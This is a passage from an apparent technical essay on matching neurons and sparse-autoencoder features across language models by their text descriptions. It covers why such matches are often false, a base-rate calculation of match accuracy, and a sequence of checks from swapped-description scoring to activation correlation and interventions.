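Other researchers have matched features without using descriptions and then compared the features' labels. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched SAE features in different layers of Gemma 2 using only the SAEs' weights. They rescaled the weights to account for each feature's activation threshold, then looked for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the weights.

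A language model then compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of the paired features and classified their meanings as the same, possibly similar or different. It made about 1,600 comparisons, following 100 features through 16 layers. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first layers, but the share began to rise after layer 10. Pairs with more similar weights were more likely to have the same meaning.

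Low agreement between labels in the early layers could reflect poor matches or poor descriptions. The rate at which matched features were active together was also low there, but it did not fall to zero, so some pairs may have been good matches with poor descriptions. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features could be more polysemantic, but their main explanation is that the SAEs in these layers differ widely in how many features are active at once, which would make the matches worse.

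Descriptions may also be too coarse to tell similar features apart. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each feature by the model's hidden states at the tokens where the feature is most active, with each state weighted by the feature's activation. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of hidden states into the other. Two features can therefore be close even if they are active on different tokens, as long as the model represents those tokens similarly.

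Cao and colleagues report that this method matches features across layers more accurately than earlier methods or a language model, and that it separates several features for adding digits that the other methods confuse. A short description such as "addition of digits" would fit all of these features. The method keeps more detail than a short description, but it requires the hidden states of both features to be in a common space, which two different models do not have.

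A good description also does not show that a feature has a counterpart. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two SAEs that differed only in their random seed and found that they shared 42% of their features. Some of the features without a counterpart still had high-scoring descriptions. The pairs of descriptions printed in the paper were selected by score, so they do not show how often the descriptions of matched features agree.

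*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tested the underlying assumption more directly, though in monkeys. It examined individual neurons in V1 and V4, two brain areas that process vision. For each pair of neurons, the researchers calculated how similar their activity was and how similar the descriptions of the images that activated them were. Pairs with similar descriptions tended to have similar activity, far more than when the researchers shuffled the neurons. But embeddings of the images themselves tracked activity more closely than embeddings of language did.

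The same test would be easy to run on MLP neurons in a single language model, where researchers can calculate every correlation without aligning tokens. If neurons with similar descriptions had unrelated activations even within one model, there would be little reason to trust descriptions to match neurons between models.

None of these studies measures how often description matching finds the right neuron in a different model family, and a literature search found no other study that does. The error rates are therefore unknown, and we can only reason about them from what researchers know about descriptions.

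### How descriptions produce wrong pairs

Generic descriptions are probably the largest source of false matches, because the same description can be true of neurons that respond to different things. For example, a neuron in model A described as "words related to time" will match any neuron in model B with a similar description, whether that neuron responds to years, clock times or the word "when".

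A possible remedy comes from document search, where a word counts for less if it is in many documents. If n of a model's N neurons have a certain word in their descriptions, one could give the word the weight

log(N / n)

With 100,000 neurons, a word that appears in 50,000 descriptions would have a weight of 0.7, and a word that appears in ten would have a weight of 9.2. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that this type of weighting helps in a related task, matching items such as entries in libraries of formal mathematics by comparing the SAE features they activate. Without weights, 56–91% of the similarity between correct matches came from features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. With weights, that share was at most 6%, and matching improved in all 78 runs. Nobody seems to have tried this weighting on neuron descriptions.

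Differences in wording can also hide a true match. *NeuronScope* reports a neuron with several descriptions, including the word "traits" when used to point out similarities within a group, the word "common", and references to shared features in general. A system that writes one description per neuron might produce "the word 'common'" for this neuron and "shared characteristics" for an identical one in another model. Lowering the threshold would recover some of these pairs but would also let in more generic matches.

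Using the same explainer for both models reduces differences in wording, but the explainer will also make the same mistakes on both. For example, one explainer described a Llama neuron that responds to the letters "ab" as responding to stability. If models A and B both have an "ab" neuron and the explainer makes this mistake on each, the two neurons will correctly match even though their description is wrong. But if model B also has a neuron that does respond to stability, it will have the same description, and model A's "ab" neuron may be matched with it instead. Agreement between two descriptions by the same explainer is therefore weaker evidence that the neurons are similar than it seems, because the explainer's mistakes can also produce it.

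Polysemantic neurons cause both kinds of error. Suppose a neuron in model A and its counterpart in model B respond to the same three things, and the explainer describes one of the three at random each time. The descriptions will agree only a third of the time. If another neuron in model B shares just one of the three meanings and has two others, the chance that both descriptions mention the shared meaning is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Three such neurons in model B will together produce, on average, as many false agreements as the real counterpart produces true ones.

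### Most matches can be wrong even if few neurons are mismatched

True counterparts are rare among neurons, so even a modest rate of false matches can swamp them. Consider a model with 100,000 neurons, of which 2% have a counterpart in another model. This is within the 1–5% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT2 models that differed only in their random seed. Suppose that description matching finds half of the counterparts and falsely matches 10% of the neurons that have none:

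- 2,000 neurons have a counterpart, and the method finds 1,000 of them.
- 98,000 neurons have no counterpart, and the method matches 9,800 of them anyway.

Of the 10,800 matches, only 1,000 are right, or about 9%. The method is correct to reject 90% of the neurons without a counterpart, but over 90% of the pairs it returns are wrong. In general, if a share c of neurons have a counterpart, the method finds a share s of them, and it falsely matches a share f of the others, then

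share of matches that are right = c·s / (c·s + (1 − c)·f)

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured s or f. The result depends heavily on the false-match rate:

| Neurons without a counterpart that are matched | True matches | False matches | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 19,600 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,800 | 9% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 980 | 51% |
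| 0.1% | 1,000 | 98 | 91% |

Most matches are right only if the false-match rate is about 1% or lower. A stricter threshold would lower that rate but also miss more true counterparts. If the method finds only 20% of the counterparts at a false-match rate of 1%, it returns 400 true matches and 980 false ones, so 29% of the matches are right.

The accuracy of the matches also depends on the share of neurons that have a counterpart. If a method finds half of the counterparts and wrongly matches 10% of the neurons without one, 21% of its matches would be right when 5% of neurons have a counterpart. With a share of 42%, which is how many features the two SAEs with different seeds had in common, 78% would be right. Description matching could therefore work reasonably well for SAE features and still fail for neurons, even if the descriptions were equally good.

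The calculation is slightly optimistic, because it leaves out neurons that have a counterpart but are matched with the wrong neuron.

### Checking whether a match is real

A researcher can treat description matches as candidates and test them. The tests below go from the cheapest to the most demanding.

1. Describe both models with the same text, explainer and prompt. Repeat this with a second selection of exemplars, and keep only the pairs that match both times.
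2. Score each neuron with the other neuron's description, and compare the result with the score of its own description.
3. Score each neuron with descriptions of other neurons from the other model, as a shuffled-description control.
4. Run both models on the same text and correlate the two neurons' activations.
5. Intervene on both neurons and compare the effects on the models' predictions.

The swap in step 2 extends the test by O'Neill and colleagues to both directions, which helps detect when one neuron responds more broadly than the other. If neuron A responds to all medical text and neuron B only to drug names, the description "names of drugs" will miss many of A's activations, and "medical text" will predict activity where B has none. Step 2 requires running each model on scoring text, but the texts can differ and their tokens don't have to be aligned.

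Step 3 is necessary because a description can fit a neuron without being specific to it. Suppose neuron B scores 0.50 with its own description and 0.45 with neuron A's description, "names of drugs". If "names of diseases" and "text about hospitals" also score 0.42, the evidence for this particular pair is weak, even if random descriptions from model A average only 0.02. The control should therefore include descriptions on related subjects as well as random ones.

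Shuffling has to be done when the descriptions are scored against activations. Shuffling the descriptions among model B's neurons and repeating the matching would give the same number of matches, because the two lists of phrases would be unchanged. The number of matches between two models therefore does not show whether the descriptions belong to the right neurons.

Step 4 compares the neurons themselves. It should include a baseline, such as the correlation with random mixtures of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues used. It should also test the neurons on text where they might differ, such as text in other languages, because these differences hardly affect the correlation on a general sample.

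False matches have similar descriptions by definition, so many would pass the swap, especially when both descriptions are accurate but broad. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 true and 9,800 false matches, steps 2 and 3 keep 80% of the true matches and half of the false ones. This leaves 800 true and 4,900 false matches, so only 14% are right. If step 4 then keeps 80% of the remaining true matches and 2% of the remaining false ones, 640 true and 98 false matches are left, and 87% are right.

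Most of the improvement in this example comes from the activations. Once both models have been run on the same text, a researcher could also compare the activations of all neurons, including the 1,000 counterparts that the descriptions missed. Starting from descriptions still reduces the number of correlations to compute from 10 billion to about 10,000, and it lets the researcher choose test texts that suit each pair.

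Step 5 is needed to find out whether the neurons have the same effect. One can switch off each neuron in its own model, run both models on the same text, and compare how the next-token probabilities change for tokens in both vocabularies. Single neurons often have little effect, so finding no change in either model would be little evidence for or against a match. A simpler check is to compare the tokens that the neurons' output weights promote and suppress, which can reveal opposite effects that steps 1 to 4 would miss.
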